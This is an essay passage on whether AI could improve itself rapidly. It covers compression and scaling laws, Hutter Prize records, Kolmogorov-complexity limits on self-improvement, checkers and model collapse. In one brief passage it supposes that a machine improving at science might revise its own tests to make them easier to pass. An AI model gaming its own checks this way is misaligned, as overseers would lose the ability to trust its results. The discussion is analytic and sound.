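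The increase since February shows that Claude has become more useful to its developers, but it doesn't show that the proportionality thesis is true. People may have handed over the easiest work first. A better test would compare several generations of models, measuring how much more capable each one was than the last and how much it sped up work on the next.

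## Why does each further gain in compression cost more?

One possible way to compare generations of AI systems is to measure how far each can compress text it hasn't seen before. Text can only be compressed so far, and programs seem to approach that limit in smaller and smaller steps. If intelligence consists in compressing well, it may also have a limit and approach it in shrinking steps.

### Why predicting is the same as compressing

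Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a program that predicts the next letter of a text. The sender doesn't need to transmit much when the program is nearly right, because the receiver's copy makes the same prediction. A technique called arithmetic coding makes this exact. If the program gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, storing the symbol takes

−log₂ p

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, so better predictions make a shorter file.

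The conversion also works in reverse, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. If adding a particular word to a text lengthens the compressed file by only a few bits, the compressor in effect assigns that word a high probability. Developers train a language model to predict text by minimising the average number of bits, so every such model is a compressor, even if nobody uses it to store files.

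No program can compress the output of a partly random source to nothing. The source's entropy is the minimum average number of bits per symbol needed to encode its output without loss. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits per flip. A program that treats the coin as fair needs 1 bit per flip, and one that puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent needs 0.52. Correcting that estimate to 90 per cent saves only another 0.05 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent increases the requirement to 0.68.

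Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so nobody can calculate its entropy this way. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated it by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. A model's score gives an upper bound on the entropy, since a better model might score lower.

### The Hutter Prize

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for it since 2006, as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) recounts. They reason that a program can compress an encyclopedia well only if it finds the regularities in it, many of which are knowledge about language and the world. For example, a program that knows some English will give "recognize speech" a much higher probability than the similar-sounding "reckon eyes peach".

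Hutter Prize contestants compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. In 2020 the extract grew from 100 megabytes to a gigabyte, and the prize fund rose from €50,000 to €500,000. The table uses the records in the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

| Extract | Date of record | Size (megabytes) | Reduction | Reduction per year since last record |
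|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | March 2006 (baseline) | 18.32 | – | – |
| | September 2006 | 17.07 | 6.8% | 13% |
| | May 2007 | 16.48 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| | May 2009 | 15.95 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| | November 2017 | 15.28 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 GB | July 2019 (baseline) | 116.67 | – | – |
| | May 2021 | 115.35 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| | July 2023 | 114.16 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| | February 2024 | 112.58 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
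| | September 2024 | 110.79 | 1.6% | 2.7% |

Until 2017 the records look like a clear case of diminishing returns. In 2023 the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explained that there had been fewer recent winners because the record had become harder to beat. The record then fell twice within seven months, each time by a larger margin than the time before. The September 2024 record still stood in April 2026.

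The table can't show how small the gains have become, because only improvements of at least 1 per cent now win money. It also doesn't record effort, which the larger prize may have increased, much as a bonus made Kitson's typesetters faster.

Some of the recent work was tailored to this particular file. The changes in *fx2-cmix*, the record-holding program, include a transformation designed for Wikipedia and a new order for the articles. *cmix-obias*, a later entry, combines 15 optimisations that make the program 76 per cent faster, and uses the time saved to run a larger neural network.

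Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* uses the same gigabyte without the prize's limits on time and memory, so it better shows how much computation further compression takes. Gzip, a common compression program, reduces the file to 323 megabytes in under two minutes. Durilca'kingsize reduces it to 128 megabytes in 23 minutes, and the leading program, nncp, to 107 megabytes in 67 hours. Durilca'kingsize takes 14 times as long as gzip to save another 195 megabytes, while nncp takes 173 times as long as Durilca'kingsize to save only 21 more. Contributors ran these programs on different machines, so the ratios are rough.

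A better method sometimes reduces both size and time. The program bsc compresses the file to about half the size that gzip does in less than a quarter of the time, although it uses about 3,000 times as much memory. The steep rise in computing resources appears among programs that are already close to the best.

The prize's rules also exclude the methods behind most recent progress in AI. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte has to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size. On a one-gigabyte file, the extra size would far exceed the savings. The contest is therefore a fair test of the shortest description of one file, but a poor guide to how fast AI can improve.

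### The scaling law for language models

Developers of language models can add both training text and parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how much each addition helps. They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the model's average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the compressed length from before, but in units of 1.44 bits. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

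This became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built using its results. In the 2022 fit, A was 406.4 and a was 0.34, so the size term is 0.35 for a model with a billion parameters, 0.16 for ten billion and 0.07 for a hundred billion. The first nine billion added parameters lower the term by about 0.19, and the next ninety billion lower it by only about 0.09.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that this fit was faulty. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents in the published paper had made the fit worse. The new values were E = 1.82, A = 482.0, a = 0.348, B = 2,085.4 and b = 0.366. The size term hardly changes, but the data term for a trillion tokens falls from 0.16 to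 0.085.

The next table uses the new values and gives each model 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio in their fit.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Gain | Distance above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | – | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

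The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row requires about 100 times as much as the one above. Halving the distance to E takes about 50 times as much computing. The curve has the same shape as psychologists' power law of practice when that law includes a shortest possible time. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the original models had at most about 16 billion parameters.

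The location of the floor is much less certain than the fact that the gains shrink. E was 1.69 in the 2022 fit and 1.82 (standard error 0.03) in the refit. That difference is almost as large as the 100-billion-parameter model's whole remaining distance to the floor. E also depends on the training text and the kind of model, so it isn't a measurement of the entropy of English.

Researchers still disagree about the formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that choices about training and curve-fitting can significantly change the conclusions. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the practical advice on dividing computing power between model size and data holds up.

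*Skaling* (2026) provides the newest of these fits, using a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, its error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's when predicting the loss of larger models, and less than half when predicting the loss with more data. For the furthest extrapolations, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

All these curves describe what happens when developers apply more resources to broadly the same method. Machines that did AI research would also look for better methods, which could lower A and B or increase the exponents. The scaling law therefore estimates the resources needed to improve models without new ideas, but an intelligence explosion would depend largely on new ideas.

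### Distant connections and rare facts

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why more text brings smaller and smaller gains. Words far apart in a text usually have only a weak connection, and a model needs enough text to distinguish that connection from coincidence before it can use it. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces apparent connections of size about 1/√P.

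Suppose the strength of real connections falls with distance n as n^(−β). The model can then use words up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The excess loss should then fall as

P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as about 0.325 on a collection of simple short stories. If β were 1, a model would need 100 times as much text to use a context ten times as long, and with this γ the longer context would remove only about half of the remaining excess.

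They also measured β, and their formula predicted how fast the loss of small models would fall on the stories and on Wikipedia articles, with no parameters adjusted to fit the result. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of whatever context is within its reach. They don't expect this to hold for simpler kinds of network, so how hard each further gain is depends on the network as well as the language.

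Rare facts can produce a similar curve. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) discusses an artificial text called a Santa Fe process. Each statement gives one fact from an infinite encyclopedia, and some facts come up far more often than others. The reader can't predict a fact the first time it appears but can predict every repetition. If the number of different facts grows as the 0.8th power of the text's length, a text ten times as long contains only 6.3 times as many different facts. The reader never runs out of new facts but has to read more and more text to find each one.

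This model predicts that excess loss falls as the amount of data raised to the power −0.2. Dębowski compares that exponent, 0.2 in size, with the roughly 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in a 2020 study, and notes that other studies have found very different values. Rare facts probably explain part of the slowdown, but the theory doesn't yet reliably predict how large the slowdown is.

### Does a longer text have more to teach?

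If a text contained only a fixed stock of regularities, a good enough learner would eventually find them all. Wolfgang Hilberg's conjecture, from 1990, implies that the stock keeps growing. In its modern form, the number of bits needed for a text of n symbols is roughly

H(n) = hn + cn^β

where h is the entropy per symbol in the long run, and β, a different exponent from Cagnetta's, is between 0 and 1. The second term counts the extra bits that a reader needs because the text so far hasn't revealed all its regularities. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts this with sources that a fixed number of parameters can describe completely, where what one half of a text reveals about the other grows only with the logarithm of its length. When a text grows from one million symbols to two million, the logarithm rises by 5 per cent, while a power of 0.8 rises by 74 per cent.

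Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, recalls that Hilberg originally proposed an exponent of 0.5 after seeing only about a dozen data points on a roughly straight line. Later estimates based on compression programs gave about 0.8 in many languages. *L²M* (2025) used language models to measure how much one block of text reveals about the next, and also found that this amount grows as a power of the length.

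Earlier neural networks could use only a short stretch of preceding text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) mentions one study whose models used at most 50 characters of context in one language and 85 in another. Large language models can use much more. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that, in many cases, the number of bits needed to encode the next character keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters.

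The conjecture gives a reason to doubt that there is a fixed stock of things to learn, but not that returns diminish. If the extra bits grow as n^0.8, the extra bits per symbol shrink as n^(−0.2), so making the text ten times as long reduces them by only 37 per cent. The total bits per symbol also cannot fall below the floor h. A learner could therefore keep discovering regularities forever while its average score barely changed.

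*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) instead attributes most of the slow decline at long distances to uncertainty about the grammar behind the text, which more context gradually reduces. If so, an ideal reader who already knew the grammar would gain little from thousands of extra characters, and the supply of regularities might be finite.

An unlimited supply of regularities also might not be very useful. Santa Fe processes obey Hilberg's conjecture even when every fact they describe is the result of a coin flip. A machine could keep learning such facts forever without understanding anything more deeply.

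### From fewer bits to more ability

Whether shrinking gains in compression limit intelligence depends on how ability varies with compression. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 language models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They tested compression on recent text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and gave every model the same context length. The average benchmark score fell almost linearly as the number of bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93, so models that compressed text better generally scored higher.

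A model's compression of mathematics papers predicted its mathematical ability much better than its compression of web pages did. Huang and colleagues left three models out of the mathematics comparison because the models seemed to have trained on some of the test questions. The researchers warned that the relationship between compression and ability may not hold for abilities a model has barely begun to acquire.

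If the line is straight, each reduction of 0.1 bits raises the score by the same number of points, and benchmark scores would show the same diminishing returns as the scaling law. But in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. They tested newer coding models on several programming languages and a wider range of tasks, including explaining and repairing code. They suggest that earlier researchers had seen only a part of the curve that looked straight.

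If the relationship is logarithmic, equal reductions in bits multiply the score by equal factors. If a reduction of 0.1 bits raised a score from 20 to 30, the next 0.1 would raise it to 45. Later reductions would therefore add more points, which would partly offset the extra resources they require. This can't continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum of 100, and neither study shows what would happen with models far better than the ones it tested.

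The last fractions of a bit might be especially valuable because a model may have to solve hard problems to save them. Suppose that a text contains the answer to a hard problem once in every 10,000 characters. A model that can't solve the problem, and has to choose among 1,000 equally plausible answers, needs about 10 bits to encode the right one, while a model that can solve it needs almost none. The second model saves only 0.001 bits per character. On the Hutter Prize file, where the record is about 0.89 bits per character, that is an improvement of roughly 0.1 per cent, too small to win any prize money.

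A small gain in compression may come from a breakthrough or from memorising facts, such as the birthplaces of minor politicians. The number of bits saved doesn't show which kind of structure a program has found. The philosophical paper *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that all compression involves some sensitivity to structure, but that compression alone doesn't determine what someone understands. It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress information, but they gain different predictive power from doing so.

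Ability can also rise without any improvement in compression. Huang and colleagues tested only models that hadn't yet been trained to answer requests. That training makes a model less suited to compressing arbitrary text, because it learns to produce answers instead of predicting whatever might come next. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions rather than accurate predictions, so a model that finds a better proof than any in its training text may be worse at predicting what people would have written. AlphaZero surpassed human chess players without learning to predict human games. Training of this kind may also have diminishing returns, but the scaling law for text doesn't describe them.

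### Is data the real limit?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by redesigning itself. He starts from Bostrom's formula for an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort to improve it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly, as it does when the returns exponent r is 0.

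Benthall then asks how hard it is to improve at prediction, which he thinks any intelligent system must do. He imagines an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It can improve in four ways:

| What improves | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation |
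| Speed | The available hardware |
| Starting beliefs | The system has no basis for changing them without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world |

Benthall concludes that a machine won't get very far by redesigning its own software, and that it would mainly need better data and faster hardware. How hard those are to get depends on the world as well as on the machine. He says this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

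The perfect calculation is a real ceiling, but Benthall doesn't show that existing systems are anywhere near it, and human learning suggests that they aren't. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person takes in about 2 gigabytes in a lifetime, whereas ten trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 40,000 gigabytes. The comparison is unfair to machines, because people also inherit brains shaped by evolution and take in sensory detail that the estimate leaves out. But the gap still leaves a lot of room for algorithms that learn more from the same text.

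Benthall's treatment of starting beliefs is also too strict for real systems. The design of a neural network makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so it works like a set of starting beliefs. Developers try many designs and keep the ones that learn best. Choosing between designs takes data, as Benthall would point out, but a small set of experiments can improve what every later system learns from its data.

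Suppose developers have ten trillion tokens and can't get any more. In the 2024 refit of the scaling law, the data term is then 0.037, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss 0.037 above E. That gap is less than a tenth of the reduction in loss from growing a model from one billion to ten billion parameters in the earlier table. A shortage of text would therefore hardly affect the average loss, but it could still matter a great deal if the last fractions of a bit come from the hardest reasoning.

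The shortage is of human text, but a machine can also learn from other data. In fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the results, a program can produce its own data. In medicine, a better algorithm can reduce the number of trials a machine needs, but it can't make each patient respond sooner.

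## Can a program give its successor more information than it has?

By one standard measure, the data a program produces on its own contain almost no information that the program lacked. Matt Mahoney used this measure to argue against recursive self-improvement. If a machine designs its successor without outside input, and each successor does the same for a billion generations, the last machine can contain only about 40 bits more information than the first. The proof is correct, but it limits intelligence only if a more capable program has to contain more information in this sense.

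### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Unlike entropy, which describes a source of data, K describes a single object. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have a very low K, because short programs can print them. A million coin flips almost always have a K of about a million, because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them. There are too few short programs to produce most strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

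Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can run in the other with a translator whose length doesn't depend on x. No procedure can calculate K for every object, but Mahoney's argument needs only an upper limit on K(x), and the length of any program that outputs x provides one.

### A billion generations

Mahoney wrote in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to a mailing list, that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can output a machine more complex than itself. This is nearly right, but the output's K can exceed the program's K by a small constant at most. Mahoney then derived a limit for a whole series of successors, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes that limit.

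Call the first program P1. It produces P2, which produces P3, and so on. To describe Pn, nobody has to write it out. It is enough to write down P1, the number n, and a fixed set of instructions: run the program, replace it with its output, repeat this n − 1 times, and print the result. Therefore

K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

where c is the length of the instructions. The term log₂ n is the number of bits needed to write n in binary, and the smaller term after it covers the cost of marking where the number ends. If n is a billion, these terms come to about 30 and 10 bits. If P1 takes up 10 gigabytes, the extra 40 bits make its billionth successor more complex by at most one part in two billion, ignoring c.

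Each generation taken alone could add a few bits, but these bits don't accumulate, even over a billion generations, because every generation follows the same instructions, so the description has to include those instructions only once.

The derivation makes several assumptions. The programs must be deterministic, since a program that flipped coins could add a bit to its successor with every flip. They must receive no outside input, not even the time of day. P1 must contain everything that determines its successors, including any test they have to pass. If engineers choose between candidates, their choices add information. Each program must finish producing its successor. Finally, the description of Pn can take any amount of time and memory to run.

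Mahoney excluded outside input on purpose. In a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he proposed that recursive self-improvement should use only information available at the start. By that standard, machine learning, education and evolution don't count, although a book about how to write books might. Hardly anything that AI companies now do to improve their models would count.

### Information about the world

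Mahoney's bound limits how complex a successor can be. An older theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what a successor can reveal about something else. If Y depends on X, and a program calculates Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, and a sensor reports the result correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report reveals about 0.53 bits about the coin. A program that sees only the report can't name the right side more than 90 per cent of the time, and neither can any successor it designs.

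The mathematician Leonid Levin proved similar results for individual objects, using K instead of averages. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) summarises both kinds of result as showing that a fixed computation can't create information about an external mechanism from nothing.

These results hold even for programs that use randomness. A program could copy a million random bits into its successor and so raise K by about a million, an increase that Mahoney's bound rules out for programs without randomness. The successor would still contain no more information about the world than the original program. The data-processing inequality is therefore the more useful limit for judging whether a sealed machine could become a better scientist.

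### Does a better program need a higher K?

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, answers a Twitter user who thought K made recursive self-improvement impossible. He defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world, and reasoned that a better predictor must have a higher K because it captures more of the world's complexity. Since no program can output a program with a higher K than its own, he concluded that none could output a better predictor.

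The weak step is the claim that better predictors have a higher K. The post points out that an ideal reasoner may have a short description, while a bad one may need a very long description because it makes so many different mistakes. One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that uses the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity is shorter than one that stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, and it also predicts better.

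Other commenters defend a narrower version of the argument. If P1 were the shortest program that could reach its level of accuracy, a more accurate successor would have to be at least as complex. This is true, but the first version of an AI that people write almost certainly won't be that short, so the argument wouldn't restrict it.

Yudkowsky made a more general case in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He accepts that a closed, deterministic system can't increase its K, but thinks K measures the wrong thing. A program could simulate the evolution of 10^44 organisms, roughly the number that have ever lived on Earth, and print the winner. The winner's K would be no higher than the program's, since the program determines who wins. A few million random changes to the organism could raise its K, but would probably kill it.

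He also suggests that the whole universe might have a K of only about 500 bits, if its laws are short enough. The Earth alone would have a much higher K, because its description would have to specify which planet to print. So a part can have a far higher K than the whole, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that K measures what something can do.

K still matters to ability. Another LessWrong commenter notes that a predictor needs a high K to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Yudkowsky observes that solving every mathematical problem up to a certain size similarly requires a complex program, but that making a program more complex doesn't enable it to solve more problems. The commenter's requirement also concerns every sequence, and most sequences are random strings that nobody needs to predict.

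### What running time adds

K ignores how long a program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show why this matters. The rules of a board game such as Go are short, and so is AlphaZero's learning method, but the trained network is large. Yet if a fixed generator supplies the random numbers, training can increase K only by the bits needed to specify how much training there was, which is about 32 bits for ten million games.

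The rules implied strong play from the beginning, but nobody could use it until a computer had done the training. Similarly, Pn might solve in a second a problem that would take P1 a million years, even if the two have almost the same K.

Yampolskiy presents an argument that overlooks this. It concludes that no program can deliberately produce a more capable one. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. The conclusion follows only if "can solve" allows any amount of time. Rewriting can still save time, because the better program, once it exists, can solve a thousand similar problems without having to be produced again.

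Mahoney's formal definition of self-improvement accounts for running time by comparing the scores that programs reach after a given number of steps. He wrote a program that satisfied the definition, and called it "rather trivial". Self-improving programs in his sense therefore exist, and they obey his bound. In the message that Denis quotes, Mahoney accepted that the definition did not distinguish self-improvement from a simple program that would get better results with more time. In another message, he asked whether a simpler program could make up for having less knowledge by using brute-force computation.

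Extra computing can also extract more information from a fixed set of data. Suppose one entry in a list of 1,024 is marked. The list contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is, but a program with time to read only half the entries obtains 5.5 bits on average. With more time it can obtain more, up to all 10.

Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 simple rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones. They gave each method the first 16 bits of a sequence and asked it to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits was right 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A method that searched through possible rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers favour giving shorter rules more weight, but with the same candidate rules this reduced the figure to 65 per cent. The results show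 that two programs can get very different amounts from the same evidence, but they weren't a test of large language models, because the neural network was tiny and had only 16 bits to learn from.

A program may not find such gains in itself. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. It might speed itself up by 20 per cent the first time and 3 per cent the second, and soon find nothing more to change. It would stop because it had exhausted its one method of optimising, not because of any limit on K.

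### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that does depend on computing time. To describe some data, one can write a program that assigns probabilities to them and then list the bits needed to encode the data using those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one that minimises

(length of the program) + (average bits needed to encode the data)

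For the chosen program, the first part is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with limited time can find in the data. The second part is the "time-bounded entropy", which is what still looks random to that observer.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and we want to describe the results of 1,000 flips. A program that treats the coin as fair is 10 bits long and leaves 1,000 bits to encode, for a total of 1,010. A program that accounts for the bias is 30 bits long but leaves only about 469 bits to encode, for a total of about 499, so it gives the better description. The epiplexity is therefore 30 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469 bits.

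The next table compares four kinds of data, each a million bits long. The generator in the table is a cryptographic program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The table assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

| Data | K | Looks random to a limited observer | Structure for a limited observer |
|---|---|---|---|
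| Zeros | very low | almost nothing | very little |
| Coin flips | about a million | about a million bits | very little |
| Generator output from a 256-bit seed | 256 plus the length of the generator | about a million bits | very little |
| Ordinary text | well below a million | most of the information | much more than in the other rows |

The generator's output is simple as measured by K. But an observer without the seed would need an impractical amount of time to discover this, so for that observer the computer has created nearly a million bits of randomness from 256.

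Computation can create structure too. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules produce small patterns that travel across the grid and interact in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, since it can simulate every cell. An observer with less time has to learn how the patterns behave, and may end up with a longer program than the one that generated the data. By this measure, a successor can learn more from the data a program produces than the program itself contains.

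It is unclear how much more information the successor could have. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in cryptography, that there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. They call this a "very modest" amount and contrast it with the power-law growth they see in some natural data. For real data they have to estimate epiplexity, for example by training a neural network and adding up how far its loss at each step exceeds its final loss. The estimate doesn't show whether the structure it measures is useful for any particular task. Epiplexity shows that a sealed program could gain from its own computing, but doesn't predict how capable it could become.

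### What outside input adds

If a program can receive input, the bound rises by up to one bit for each bit received. A connection that delivers a million bits per second can provide 40 bits in 40 microseconds and about 86 billion in a day. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of human behaviour at 10 bits per second. A person giving feedback at that rate would provide 40 bits in four seconds, matching a billion generations of sealed self-improvement.

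These are upper limits. Repetitive input adds less, and a test that a program either passes or fails adds at most one bit. Human learning also depends heavily on input. By Mahoney's figures, about 10^7 bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10^9 bits, so at least 99 per cent of what a person can learn isn't in the genes.

Some useful tests add almost no information in this sense. A program that checks mathematical proofs is fairly short, so P1 could include one from the start, and all the checker's later results would follow from P1. Yudkowsky argues that an isolated mind could, in principle, work out by imagining stars any mathematics it could learn by looking at them. Observation shows which possible world is real. For mathematics, a machine mainly needs computing time and a reliable way to reject mistakes.

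### Why imitation is not improvement

Zenil and colleagues are concerned with that second requirement. They ask what happens when developers train a language model to predict the output of its predecessor. Let Q be the old model's probabilities and R the new model's. The new model's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) is the number of extra bits that the new model needs because its probabilities differ from the old model's. This is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor, by this standard, is an exact copy.

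Suppose the old model answers a certain question correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A successor that does the same has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the old model's answers. A successor that is right 90 per cent of the time has a higher loss, 1.10 bits, so training on those answers would push it back towards 70 per cent. In practice, imperfect training will make the successor differ from the old model, but nothing in this process makes the differences improvements.

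Outside data can move successive models toward its source. Suppose each generation learns from a mixture in which a share α comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the previous model. Each round then multiplies the gap between model and source by 1 − α. If the source is always right, the model above starts with a gap of 30 percentage points. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap falls to 3 points after nine rounds and approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size, so the model never gets above 85 per cent.

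The share of outside data can therefore shrink to almost nothing without stopping the improvement, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. However, the improvement only brings the model closer to the source of that data, so if the source were human answers, the model would end up imitating people.

A checker doesn't have this limitation. If it rejects every wrong answer, developers can train the successor on the correct answers alone. The successor can then go from 70 to 100 per cent on this question, although the old model wrote all its training data. Zenil and colleagues accept that self-play in chess and Go works for a similar reason, because the program doesn't control the rules or who wins. AlphaZero is therefore not a closed loop in their sense, but it is in Mahoney's, since all its information is there at the start.

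They also compared three ways of updating a guess about a hidden rule. Each began with 8 bits of a sequence produced by one of 48 rules and added one bit per cycle for 14 cycles.

| Source of each new bit | Correct predictions at the end | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own best guess | 54% | 2% |
| The true value at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true value where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

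In all three cases, the program's current guess agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement did not show which programs were improving.

The result is hardly surprising, because two of the methods received true information and the third received none. Identifying one of the 11,250 possible rules takes about 13.5 bits, so the first 8 bits can't be enough, however cleverly a program processes them. The most successful method needed five more on average, for a total of 13, so it wasted very little. The experiment illustrates the data-processing inequality well, but it doesn't show how a program would perform with a checker that adds no new facts.

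Keeping the checker reliable as the machine improves is harder. Chess has fixed rules, but a machine improving at science may also have to revise its tests, and could make them easier to pass. Using a second language model as judge may not help much if both models make the same mistakes. Zenil and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared models' predictions of simple digit sequences. Models from the same family departed from the simple patterns in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families did (0.29), though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing another result and call it exploratory.

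### Model collapse

Imitating a predecessor can also make a model worse. When models train on the output of earlier models, loss or distortion can build up, which researchers call "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2024. Rare events tend to disappear first.

Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of a model's output, and the next model learns its word frequencies from a sample of 100 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample won't contain the word. The new model then never uses it, so no later model can learn it. A larger sample is less likely to miss this word, but a fact that appears once in a million sentences has the same 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a million sentences.

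Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two words drawn at random are different. If each generation learns only from N words produced by the last, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With 100 words, it halves about every 69 generations, and eventually only one word remains. This model covers only the copying of word frequencies. Neural networks also generalise from their training data, so they may lose diversity faster or slower.

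Whether a model collapses depends on what its developers do with the data. According to Zenil and colleagues, most reports of collapse concern models whose developers replaced the old data with new output in each generation. Other researchers have prevented the decline by adding new output to the original data, or by correcting the output before training on it. A model can therefore train on a high proportion of machine-written text without collapsing, though it won't necessarily improve.

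### Twenty-six models and an ideal predictor

Some researchers have suggested that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If language models were close to this ideal, more computing might be all they needed. Zenil and colleagues doubt that they are close, because training a model to predict text doesn't by itself include any preference for short programs.

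They tested the idea on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. They listed 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, from constants and repeating patterns to more complicated rules. They gave shorter programs more weight, with the simplest receiving about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex. They then compared 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far.

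An ideal mixture that includes this counting method with a weight of one tenth assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the method does, so it never needs more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the method needs. None of the 26 models stayed within this limit. On its worst 24-digit sequence, the best model needed 4.5 bits more than the counting method, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

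Results were more mixed on longer sequences. The three models closest to the limit settled at about 7 to 13 extra bits over 256 digits, as an ideal mixture would if it gave the counting method less weight. Three others kept falling further behind. Larger models did better in one family and worse in another, but part of the improvement disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit. Further training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference.

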